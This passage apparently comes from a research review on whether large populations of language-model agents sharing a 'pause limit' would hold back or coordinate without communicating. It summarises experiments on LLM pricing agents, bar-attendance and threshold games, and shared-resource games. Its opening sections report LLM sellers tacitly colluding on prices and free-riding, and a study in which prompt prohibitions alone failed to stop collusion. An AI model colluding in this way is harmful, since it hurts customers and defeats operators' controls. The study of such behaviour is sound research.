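Mixing models did not reduce collusion overall. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a Δ of 92%, more than either model did alone, but a market with one seller of each model reached only 2%. Markets that included GPT-5 nano settled on stable prices in at most 5 of 20 runs, while all other markets did so in at least 14.

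These stable prices don't seem to depend much on punishment. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude sellers lowered their price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini sellers only 22%. Yet a seller could gain a lot by undercutting. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20, but one that drops to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. The agents seem to have held back mostly out of habit, which a more aggressive newcomer could exploit.

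Free-riding appeared in the mixed markets. Gemini opened at the highest price and did the most to keep prices up, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less. If different models share a pause limit, the more cautious ones may likewise do less work while the others use the capacity this leaves under the limit.

#### Finding different roles

The agents in the running example would have to divide into fast and slow ones to use the whole limit. Language-model sellers have sometimes taken on different roles without communicating, but only when something already set them apart. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), described by Lee, two firms could each produce two goods, and each withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters. The larger model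 led on price and the smaller one followed, and their prices ended up 21% above the competitive level, although this took 458 rounds. Agents with different workloads or abilities might therefore divide a limit more easily than identical copies, which have no such differences to guide them.

Instructions are a less certain way to change what agents do together. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. But Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied markets where pairs of language models chose quantities, and found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt alone didn't reduce it, while external enforcement did. An operator that wants restraint probably shouldn't rely on instructions alone either.

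### More than two sellers

Adding sellers usually weakens collusion, but not steadily. Keppo and colleagues report that the average price was 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures understate the increase because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The table shows both benchmarks recalculated from the paper's demand formula, assuming its other settings stayed the same.

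| Sellers | Average rounds until prices met the stability condition | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price on average. A group of five never settled on stable prices, but even its lowest final price was well above the competitive level. Adding sellers beyond three therefore most clearly affects how long they take to settle, if they do at all.

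Frick's sellers show a smaller decline. The profit gain Δ averaged about 30% with two sellers and 25% with three, and the share of forced price cuts that were unprofitable fell from 36% to 30%. With four sellers, profit gains were lower still, and many of the cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods. Frick notes that the decline is consistent with earlier Q-learning results.

The high profits in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets show that some models can collude with four sellers, although laboratory markets of four people were never collusive. None of these experiments has more than five sellers. Douglas and colleagues conjecture that a larger and more varied group would make the same choices less often and so collude less.

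### Petrol stations and credit cards

Field evidence suggests that pricing software can also weaken competition in real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, many of which began using such software after 2017. Bichler and colleagues report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% where both adopted it but did not change significantly where only one did. The increase developed over about two years, which suggests that the software learned to charge more. The increase doesn't show how the software did this, and the clearest result comes from markets with only two sellers.

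A published limit can also give sellers a price to coordinate on. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found this in the American credit-card market, where lenders tended to charge the highest interest rate the law allowed even when competition could have pushed it lower. The equivalent for agents would be to split a published pause limit equally, though each agent would have to work out its share and expect the others to do the same, whereas a lender could read its rate directly from the law.

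### From two sellers to a population under a pause limit

These markets differ from a large population under a pause limit in four main ways.

| | Pricing duopoly | Population under a pause limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2, with a few experiments on up to 5 | Possibly hundreds or more |
| What each agent observes | Usually its rival's last price | Its own work and perhaps the total |
| Who can be punished | The rival that cut its price | Everyone at once |
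| How a loss arises | Gradually, as prices fall | Suddenly, when the total passes the limit |

**Number of agents.** Q-learning can be manageable even in a large population. If 100 agents each work at 5 or 10 tasks an hour, there are only 101 possible totals, so an agent that remembers the last total needs a table of 202 entries, compared with 3,375 in Calvano's market. But the other 99 agents are learning too, so the value of each entry keeps changing. Time is also a problem, because even Frick's faster algorithm needed years of hourly rounds, while an agent hired for one job may last only a few hours. Language models can be faster. Lee's Claude sellers settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds.

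In most of these markets, a seller can see who undercut whom. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one seller's past prices from its rival reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. Agents that see only a total have less information than either seller in that pair, since a total of 560 doesn't reveal which agents went fast. Waltman and Kaymak's results suggest that restraint can sometimes emerge without this information, but in their market holding back always had some visible effect on profit.

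When one of two sellers cuts its price in retaliation, it hurts the seller that undercut it and gives up some profit itself. But an agent in a group of 100 that speeds up in retaliation brings a pause closer for all the others, most of which did nothing wrong. A pause also affects agents that did nothing wrong, but the operator imposes it, so the agents don't need to learn to punish one another. The failure of many simulated sellers to develop effective punishments therefore doesn't show that agents would ignore a pause.

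In a market, each price cut takes some customers from the other sellers, so everyone gets feedback on every choice. Under a pause limit, an agent that goes fast gains 5 extra tasks an hour until the group's total passes 600 and triggers a pause. Suppose each of the 100 agents goes fast a fifth of the time and loses 100 tasks in a pause. Going fast raises an agent's chance of a pause by about 10 percentage points, so on average it loses about 5 more tasks than it gains. But pauses happen in 44% of hours anyway, and each one changes the agent's result by 100 tasks. An agent that learned only from its own results would need about 800 hours at each speed, or over two months in total, to distinguish the average loss from chance, and the other agents would have to behave the same way throughout.

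## Simulations of dividing limited room without communication

Agents that are willing to hold back still have to work out which of them should. The sellers in the pricing markets could all hold back at once and do well, but if all the agents under a pause limit do the same, much of the permitted work can go undone. Suppose each of the 100 agents can only work at 10 tasks an hour or wait. A limit of 600 tasks an hour then allows 60 agents to work, and the other 40 must wait. If all 100 reason alike, either they all work, for a total of 1,000 tasks an hour, or they all wait and nothing gets done.

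Researchers have simulated this problem since the 1990s, first with simple programs and recently with language models. In most of these simulations, agents that act when there is no room lose out, but agents that wait do not. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether agents can divide the room than of whether the prospect of a pause would motivate them to.

### A bar with room for sixty

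The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Every week, people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a threshold, often 60% of the population. They know past attendance but not one another's plans. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) assigns a gain for going when there is room, a loss for going when the bar is crowded, and zero for staying home.

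No forecast can be right if everyone uses it, because if all 100 people expect a quiet night they all go, and if they all expect a crowd nobody does. Arthur gave each simulated person several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week". Each person follows whichever of their rules has recently been most accurate.

Attendance then hovers around the threshold, with large swings. If 70 people follow rules that predict a quiet night, all 70 go and the bar is crowded. Because their rules were wrong, some of them switch to rules that predicted a crowd, so they stay home the next week. If only 50 people go, the rules that predicted a crowd are wrong, and some of the people who stayed home switch. Errors in either direction push attendance back toward 60.

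This works only because people follow different rules. If everyone expected the same attendance as last week, all 100 people would come the week after 50 did, then nobody would, then all 100 would again.

Even with varied rules, an average near 60 means attendance exceeds 60 in many weeks. The same swing in a population of agents would set off a pause, so agents that behaved like Arthur's drinkers would need a target some way below the limit.

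An aggregate pause rule also removes the feedback that keeps attendance steady in these simulations. A person who stays home on a crowded night has made the right choice and loses nothing. A pause stops the agents that waited as well as those that worked, so an agent that expects too many others to work gains nothing by waiting. Pausing only the agents that worked would restore the feedback.

### The minority game

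In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into a game in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. As Polenakis and colleagues describe it, each agent looks at which side won in the last M rounds, which gives 2ᴹ possible histories. It has a few lookup tables, each listing a move for every history. After each round, the agent scores all its tables, including those it didn't use, by how well they would have done, then follows the one with the highest score.

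The number of possible tables determines how far the agents can spread out. If they remember two rounds, there are four histories and only 16 possible tables. When 101 agents hold two tables each, every table has about 13 holders on average, and those following the same table always move together. If the agents moved in blocks of 13, the number on one side would typically vary by about 18, compared with about 5 if each agent tossed a coin.

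Varied strategies can do better than coin tosses when some agents follow a table and a similar number follow its exact opposite, because their moves cancel out. According to Polenakis and colleagues, the swings shrink as the number of agents grows relative to the number of histories. The swings can't keep shrinking indefinitely, because a growing population eventually has to share tables.

Copies of one language model with the same prompt could be an extreme case, with every agent holding the same table.

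### Regular goers and regular abstainers

Agents can also divide the room by settling into fixed roles. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites Duncan Whitehead's 2008 paper, *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, as finding that reinforcement learning sorts people into those who always go to the bar and those who never do.

Reinforcement learners repeat whatever has worked for them. Someone whose first visits fall on quiet nights becomes more likely to go again, while someone who keeps meeting a crowd becomes more likely to stay home. These differences grow until about 60 people always go and 40 never do, with early luck determining which of the vast number of possible splits results. Nobody then has a reason to change, because a regular who stayed home would miss a pleasant evening and a newcomer would make the bar crowded.

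This outcome uses all the room, but 40 of the agents never work. A company that owns all 100 might not mind which ones are idle, whereas 100 separate owners probably would. The roles also take time to form and depend on a stable population, so agents that each exist for only one job might never develop them.

Sorting becomes harder when there are more roles to fill. Polenakis and colleagues describe a version with as many restaurants as customers, in which each restaurant can serve one person and turns everyone away if two or more arrive. When a large population of customers chooses at random, about 37% are served. Learning raises that share to between 50% and 80%.

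### Language models at the bar

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments, each with three or four language-model agents and between 30 and 100 rounds. In each round, one or two units of a shared resource were available, and each agent either requested one unit or held off. The agents knew the size of the group and the number of units. They saw how many agents had made requests in the last 5 to 10 rounds but could not communicate. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was enough or holding off when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

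The main comparison is between groups of four agents with room for two. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. In other runs, three agents built on larger models competed for one unit, all with the same one- or two-sentence personality description. Trend-followers, for example, were told that low attendance would probably stay low.

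The table compares two benchmarks with how often the agents asked for too much. In the first, each agent requests at random with a probability that makes average demand equal capacity. In the second, calculated from the scoring rule, each agent requests with the probability at which requesting and holding off earn the same score, so no agent gains by changing.

| Group | Units available | Rounds with too many requests | Calibrated coin flips | Self-interested random choice |
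|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four larger models | 2 | 72.5% | 31% | 57% |
| Four smaller models | 2 | 53.8% | 31% | 57% |
| Three cautious agents | 1 | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| Three contrarians | 1 | 70% | 26% | 50% |
| Three trend-followers | 1 | 81% | 26% | 50% |
| Three optimists | 1 | 89% | 26% | 50% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that the models coordinate worse than coin flips and that greater ability makes this worse. Coin flips are a demanding standard, however, because the agents were told to maximise their own scores. If three of four agents request, the fourth scores a point for holding off, and none of the three can raise its score by switching. Constant overload is therefore an equilibrium. The smaller models came close to the self-interested benchmark, and only the larger ones were well above it.

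Correlated choices also can't fully explain the larger models' result, because these agents asked too often on average. An overload requires at least three agents to ask, so an overload rate of 72.5% means average demand was at least about 2.2 units when only two were available.

The comparison by model size has other weaknesses. Personality descriptions and the method of adding randomness varied between runs, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that this may have affected the result. One of their breakdowns also conflicts with the 72.5% overload rate, unless the two figures come from different runs. Of the 20 agents in the four-agent, larger-model runs, 19 are in a category whose 42 members joined in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. An overload rate of 72.5% would require the average agent to join in at least 54% of rounds. The models are also one or more generations old, and groups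 of three or four are much smaller than most populations that an operator would want to limit.

The agents formed something like regular goers and abstainers. About half requested a unit in 85% of rounds, and a quarter did so in only 20%. The second group went an average of 74 rounds in a row without getting a unit. Much of this split came from the personality descriptions, since most cautious agents became abstainers and most optimists became regulars. There were also too many regulars, so their requests rarely succeeded.

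#### Agents that can talk

An earlier experiment allowed conversation. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents in a simulated space with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. The agents moved one step at a time and exchanged messages with others nearby. Nobody gave them a task or told them how many agents were in the bar.

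In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to about 12 and settled slightly above it. Agents inside stayed in 76% of steps when the bar was comfortable but only 42% when it was crowded. Those that had been inside longest were more likely to remain. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

Settling slightly above the threshold would be a failure under a pause rule, because a pause stops everyone the first time the total goes over. Discomfort was a milder warning that the agents could act on gradually. The agents' conversations may not have helped much. Fewer agents left the bar once they began sharing hashtags such as "#collaboration", although departures had started to fall slightly earlier.

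#### Seeing what the others did

Giving agents more information about one another can make the swings worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, play 20 rounds of El Farol with a bar that had room for six. An agent that went gained 10 if there was room and lost 2 if there was not, while an agent that stayed home gained 1. All the agents learned the attendance after each round. The researchers then let some of them also see the past choices of particular others.

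Without this extra view, the groups' average score was 192, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones. When every agent could see every other agent's past choices, it fell to 125. Scores for simple alternatives, worked out from the same payoffs, put these numbers in perspective:

| How the ten agents choose | Group score |
|---|---|
| All stay home every round | 128 |
| Language-model agents seeing all past choices | 125 |
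| Language-model agents seeing only attendance | 192 |
| Each tosses a coin every round | About 510 |
| Six go and four stay home every round | 821 |

With full information, the agents did about as badly as if the bar had been closed. A small amount of information did no harm. Each link let one agent see another's choices, and 90 links were possible. Groups with 25 links scored 196, and groups with 70 scored 154.

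The experiment used one small model, and the prompt described going to the bar as "usually the better choice". Ilami and Heydari also chose settings that made attendance swing, so that information could have an effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The result matters for a pause rule because individual records are the most reliable way to enforce restraint. An operator can keep these records and act on them without showing every agent what the others did.

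### Why copies move together

A group's total can be badly wrong even when each agent acts at the right rate on average. Suppose each of N agents works with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Mori and Johnson give the variance of the number of working agents as

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

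If 100 agents each toss a fair coin every hour to decide whether to work, about 50 work. The number typically varies by 5 and exceeds 60 in only about 2% of hours. With a correlation of just 0.1 between agents' choices, it typically varies by 16 or 17 and exceeds 60 in roughly a quarter of hours. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice between any two agents, but its effect on the total grows with the population because there are more pairs.

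Copies of one model needn't be correlated in this way, because their replies usually involve some random sampling, and two copies with the same prompt can answer differently. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) looked for conditions in which copies stop answering differently.

In the simulations, groups of four separate copies of a model each decided whether to participate in an activity, with a target of one-third participation. Every agent in a group received the same loss, the squared difference between the actual and target fractions, so none could gain at the others' expense. The loss is lowest, at 0.007, when exactly one agent participates. If each agent participates independently with probability one-third, the average loss is 0.056.

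The prompt also contained a line with an identifier unrelated to the task, a long random code of the kind that software uses to label records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still tended to read it as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. The outcome then depended on who had which identifier.

| Identifying line in the four prompts | What the groups did | Average loss |
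|---|---|---|
| A different random identifier or number for each agent | Participated at close to independent rates | 0.041 to 0.051 |
| One random identifier for the whole group | Made the same choice in 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups | 0.21 and 0.19 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | Nearly all participated | 0.385 and 0.368 |

With a shared identifier, each agent still participated about a third of the time, but the loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times that of independent draws and well above 0.111, the loss if nobody ever participated. Sharing an identifier would have a much more visible effect in the 100-agent example. If every agent read the same identifier for the hour and worked when it fell in the lowest 60% of the range, all 100 would work in 60% of hours and none in the rest, even though each agent's own log would show the correct 60% rate.

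The third row of the table shows a separate problem. The identifiers in that row began with the time of creation, so they differed only in their later digits and all fell in the lowest third of the range. These agents participated too often, as the larger models did in Mori and Johnson's experiments. Correcting their average rate would help them, but it would not help the groups with a shared identifier, whose average was already right.

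Identical prompts alone didn't cause the unanimity. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifier, only 39% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices. Gemini never participated without an identifier. The effect also varied between models, and groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were unanimous in only 33% of cases with a shared identifier.

In a later test, telling each agent to participate with probability one-third, "at random and independently of the other agents", helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups still made a unanimous choice, compared with expected rates of 18% and 40%.

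Using several models might not help much either. On one set of identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, whereas independent choices would have matched in 53%. The researchers did not test mixed groups, but the result suggests that a population can be more uniform than a list of its models implies, at least when all its members read the same field.

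### Giving each agent a different number

Private random numbers are a simple remedy. When each agent in the participation experiment had its own random number between 0 and 1, all 768 answers from the three models followed the same rule, which was to participate exactly when the number was below one-third. Their losses were close to those of independent draws.

The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues tested whether numbers also help when each agent has its own goal and nobody specifies a target. In its last stage, nine agents had jobs left, with room for six on the larger server and two on the smaller one. After learning that the larger server had recovered, four of the five models tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sent nearly every request there. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did worse by sending two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server.

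Self-interest doesn't explain this crowding. If the other eight agents choose the larger server, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the smaller one. The agents had not been told how many jobs were left, but telling Claude Haiku 5.5 this number did not change its choices.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same number, and in others, each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same full set of numbers, so any difference between them came from how the researchers distributed the numbers.

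| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The table shows the average number of jobs completed out of a possible eight. For both models, the overall share of requests to each server was nearly the same whether the numbers matched or differed. Different numbers spread those requests within each group. Nine agents choosing independently at random could expect to complete at most 7.40 jobs, so the two models came close without any instructions. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher.

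The other two models in this comparison barely responded. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose the larger server, and GPT-6 Luna almost always did. Haiku changed only when a rule assigned every agent number to a server. It followed that rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna did worse with a partial rule, which sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server and let the rest choose. Too many of the rest also chose the smaller server, and completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25.

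With random numbers, the total still varies by chance, as it did with independent choices in the single-round theory. If the 100 agents each work with probability 0.6, more than 60 work in about 46% of hours. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces this to about 2%, but the agents then do, on average, a sixth less work than permitted.

Giving each of the 100 agents a different number from 1 to 100 can remove this variation. Suppose each agent adds its number to the hour, divides by 5, and waits if the remainder is 0 or 1. Exactly 40 agents wait every hour, and each agent waits two hours in five. No agent has to send a message, but the operator has to assign the numbers and replace any agent that leaves.

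The agents would also all have to use the same rule, and the participation experiment suggests they may not find a suitable one unprompted. When GPT-6 Sol's four agents were numbered 1 to 4, they took on different roles, with agent 3 participating in every group and agent 2 in only 2% of them. But an average of 2.3 agents participated, well above the target of 1.3. An operator that hands out numbers should therefore probably supply the rule as well, but the operator would then be assigning the roles, and the agents would no longer be coordinating tacitly.

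### When agents only have to agree

The habits that make copies crowd together help when everyone should choose the same thing. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. No number is better than another, yet people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out to everyone.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models matching questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They had trouble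 mostly with answers that stood out for cultural reasons.

Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families, because their answers were less varied. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. That habit would create a focal point only if every agent saw the list in the same order.

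Focal points can also assign different roles when something visible sets the agents apart. In one game from Aharon and colleagues, two players at different places on a board each decide who should get each disk, and both receive a penalty if they disagree. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. Agents under a pause limit could, for example, let those with the most urgent work go first, but identical copies with identical jobs have no such difference to use.

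Another of Ilami and Heydari's games is closer to dividing a shared total. The same ten Qwen agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the sum equal a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Judging from the reported scores, the groups missed by about 67 on average when agents could not see one another's choices and by about 44 when they could see them all. Seeing everyone's choices had harmed the group in the El Farol game, but it helped here, where the agents could all move in the same direction. However, this game had no penalty for going over the target, whereas under a pause rule each sum that was too high would have stopped the agents.

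Agents under a limit may need to choose different speeds or only agree on the same one, depending on the available speeds and the level of the limit. The table shows what the 100 agents would have to do to use as much of the limit as possible without exceeding it.

| Speeds available (tasks an hour) | Limit | Best combination | What happens if all agents choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 500 | All work at 5 | They can use the whole limit |
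| Any speed | 600 | All work at 6 | They can use the whole limit |
| 5 or 10 | 600 | 80 work at 5 and 20 at 10 | They waste 100 tasks or cause a pause |
| 0 or 10 | 600 | 60 work and 40 wait | They do nothing or cause a pause |

In the first two cases, an equal share fits within the limit, so copies that reason alike have an advantage if they know the limit and the number of agents. In the last two cases, reasoning alike is a disadvantage unless the agents have different numbers or something else that distinguishes them.

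Crowding also does no harm when there is enough room. In a variation of the server experiment with six jobs remaining instead of nine, Ezaki and colleagues' agents still all chose the larger server, and this time it completed every job. 50 agents that each work at 10 likewise cannot exceed a limit of 600, however closely their choices match.

An operator can sometimes change which case applies by letting agents run at intermediate speeds. The cases in the last two rows of the table then become the case in the second row, and willing agents no longer have to decide who waits. This works for tasks that an agent can slow down or spread out, such as processing a queue of documents, but not for jobs that need a whole machine or have to finish within the hour. Equal shares also waste capacity when some agents have little to do.

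## Language-model agents tested on costly restraint

Ezaki and colleagues' agents crowded onto one server when each would have had a better chance elsewhere, so that experiment is poor evidence on whether agents will give something up for a group. Three studies from 2026 test this more directly, using games in which language models must give something up to hold back, and the whole group loses unless enough members do so. None of the games includes a pause.

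### Equal shares at almost any risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues had run with people, using the same rules. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool did not reach 120 units, they risked losing whatever they had left. Players could see one another's contributions, whereas agents under a pause limit usually could not.

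The researchers chose five models of the kind a company might run in large numbers and had them play 3,950 games. In some games, all six players were copies of one model, and the risk of loss ranged from 0% to 100%. In others, the researchers reworded the prompt, gave a model five scripted partners, or mixed two models in one group. Each condition had ten games.

A group gets the highest average payoff by paying exactly 120 units if the risk is above 50% and nothing if it is below. Four of the five models instead paid about an equal share of the 120, 20 units each, at every risk above zero. People in the same game had reached the 120-unit target more often when the risk was higher.

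At zero risk, a group that misses the target keeps all its money, so any payment is a pure loss. Four of the five models paid anyway. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk but a full share at 10% risk.

The table shows the average number of units each player paid, first with the standard prompt and then with a neutral prompt stating that only the model's own final payoff mattered.

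| Model | Standard, no risk | Standard, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

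### Habit or incentive

Caution could explain why a model pays at a 10% risk. A disaster leaves a player with nothing, so a very cautious player might accept a sure loss to avoid it. But neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying at zero risk, because the payment doesn't help anyone.

During the game, the researchers also asked the models separately whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target earned more on average than paying nothing and missing it. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

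In other games, the models played with five scripted partners. If the partners never pay, the target is out of reach, and if they always pay 4, the group reaches it without any help. Either way, a player does best by paying nothing. Every model paid something in every one of these games. Some early payments might have been reasonable while a model was still learning what its partners would do, but Qwen and Grok each paid another 11 or 12 units, on average, after the target had become impossible to reach.

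The models responded to their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments across games with fixed-amount partners, while risk level, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose its best reply.

Together, these results look much more like a habit of contributing one's share than a calculation about the risk. An operator might welcome this habit, because agents with it would hold back even if the pause was too short to deter a self-interested agent. In the running example, each of the 100 agents would settle on 6 tasks an hour if it could choose that speed.

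However, the equal share was unusually easy to find in this game, because it was 2 units a round, one of only three options, and the standard prompt hinted at it twice. When the researchers removed the hints, no model contributed less, but Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok's from 35.1 to the full 40. Agents under a pause limit could likewise hold back more than they need to and leave most of the permitted work undone. They also couldn't calculate an equal share without knowing how many agents there were.

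The habit also depends on the instructions. Replacing loaded words such as "disaster" made little difference to most models. Adding a sentence about the player's own payoff nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's payments at zero risk, and greatly reduced Qwen's payments at every risk level. With that sentence added, GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to following the incentives, paying 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. An agent told only to finish as many tasks as possible has a similar instruction, so the right-hand side of the table may better predict its behavior. The researchers tested only one wording of the sentence, and only with groups of identical models.

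### One lapse in the last round

Qwen's groups reached the target in 2% of their games. Its players usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. They were about equally likely to do this whether or not their payment was needed, so they seem to have been responding to the round number rather than to the amount in the pool.

One player of this kind could make an otherwise successful group fail. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When a mixed group entered the last round needing exactly one equal share from each player to reach the target, Qwen players contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini players.

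Groups that included more generous models could make up for the lapse. Claude players tended to contribute slightly more than their share, and one Grok player was enough to rescue five Qwen players in most games. But generosity also encouraged free-riding. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half its usual amount.

An exact equal split under a pause limit would be just as fragile. If all 100 agents work at 6 tasks an hour, the total is at the limit of 600, and one agent that speeds up to 10 causes a pause. If they all aim for 5.9 instead, they give up less than 2% of the permitted work, and it takes three agents speeding up to 10 to cause a pause. Lapses near the end could be more common in a real population than in this game, because agents finish their jobs at different times and some would always be in their last hour.

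### Threshold games with up to 256 players

A group of six is much smaller than the populations an operator might want to limit. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by having each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which played all 20 rounds without calling the model again.

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies as programs under "Collective" instructions, such as to be altruistic, and 512 under "Selfish" instructions, such as to be opportunistic. The programs received the number of players who had held back in earlier rounds but not their identities, much like agents that see only a published total.

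In each round of the threshold game, a player who holds back gives up 1 point, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group holds back. A player therefore loses twice as much from the group's failure as it gains by not holding back. The ratio is the same in the running example with a one-hour pause (10 tasks lost against 5 gained).

This is a weak incentive, because in a single round holding back benefits a player only if they have at least an even chance of being decisive. If all players hold back at random with the same probability, that chance can't exceed 44% in a group of four or about 10% in a group of 64. Any restraint has to come from the instructions or from repeated play.

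When the researchers ran the programs against every possible history of a short four-player game, Collective strategies held back 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and Selfish ones did so 19% to 24% of the time.

Willis and colleagues then mixed Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored a group 0% if it fell one player short of the threshold every round and 100% if exactly half its players held back. For all three models, groups scored highest when about half of the strategies were Collective. Claude's groups still scored well with about 60% Selfish strategies, GPT's with about 55%, and Gemini's with about 50%. Once most strategies were Selfish, scores fell faster in larger groups.

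Chance probably explains much of this difference. Suppose each player holds back 40% of the time. A group of four will still reach its threshold of two in about 52% of rounds, because the share of players holding back varies a lot from round to round in a small group. A group of 256 will reach its threshold of 128 in less than one round in 1,000. If each player holds back 60% of the time instead, the group of 256 almost never fails, while the group of four fails in 18% of rounds. A large population under a pause limit could therefore be quite dependable if its agents chose independently and held back somewhat more often than needed, but it would fail almost every time if they fell short by a similar margin.

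In groups with mostly Collective strategies, by contrast, more players held back than the threshold required. The game's payoffs imply that a group of 64 scores about 75% if everyone always holds back and 24% if nobody ever does. The excess lowered scores, but far less than a shortage.

### A shared reserve that ran dry

Researchers have tested language models on shared resources since at least 2024, when Piatti and colleagues published GovSim. Reid and colleagues report that groups of models in GovSim drew on a renewable resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models mostly used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Later results were more mixed. In a shared-resource game run by Willis and colleagues, groups of strategies that Claude or GPT wrote under the Collective instruction did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well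 in groups of four but achieved only half of the possible improvement in groups of 64.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents begin to deplete a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user that had a solar-style surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short every night. They could cut some of their demand or draw on the reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and started half full. If their own batteries and the reserve could not meet the remaining demand, they drew on the public grid, which counted as a failure to supply themselves.

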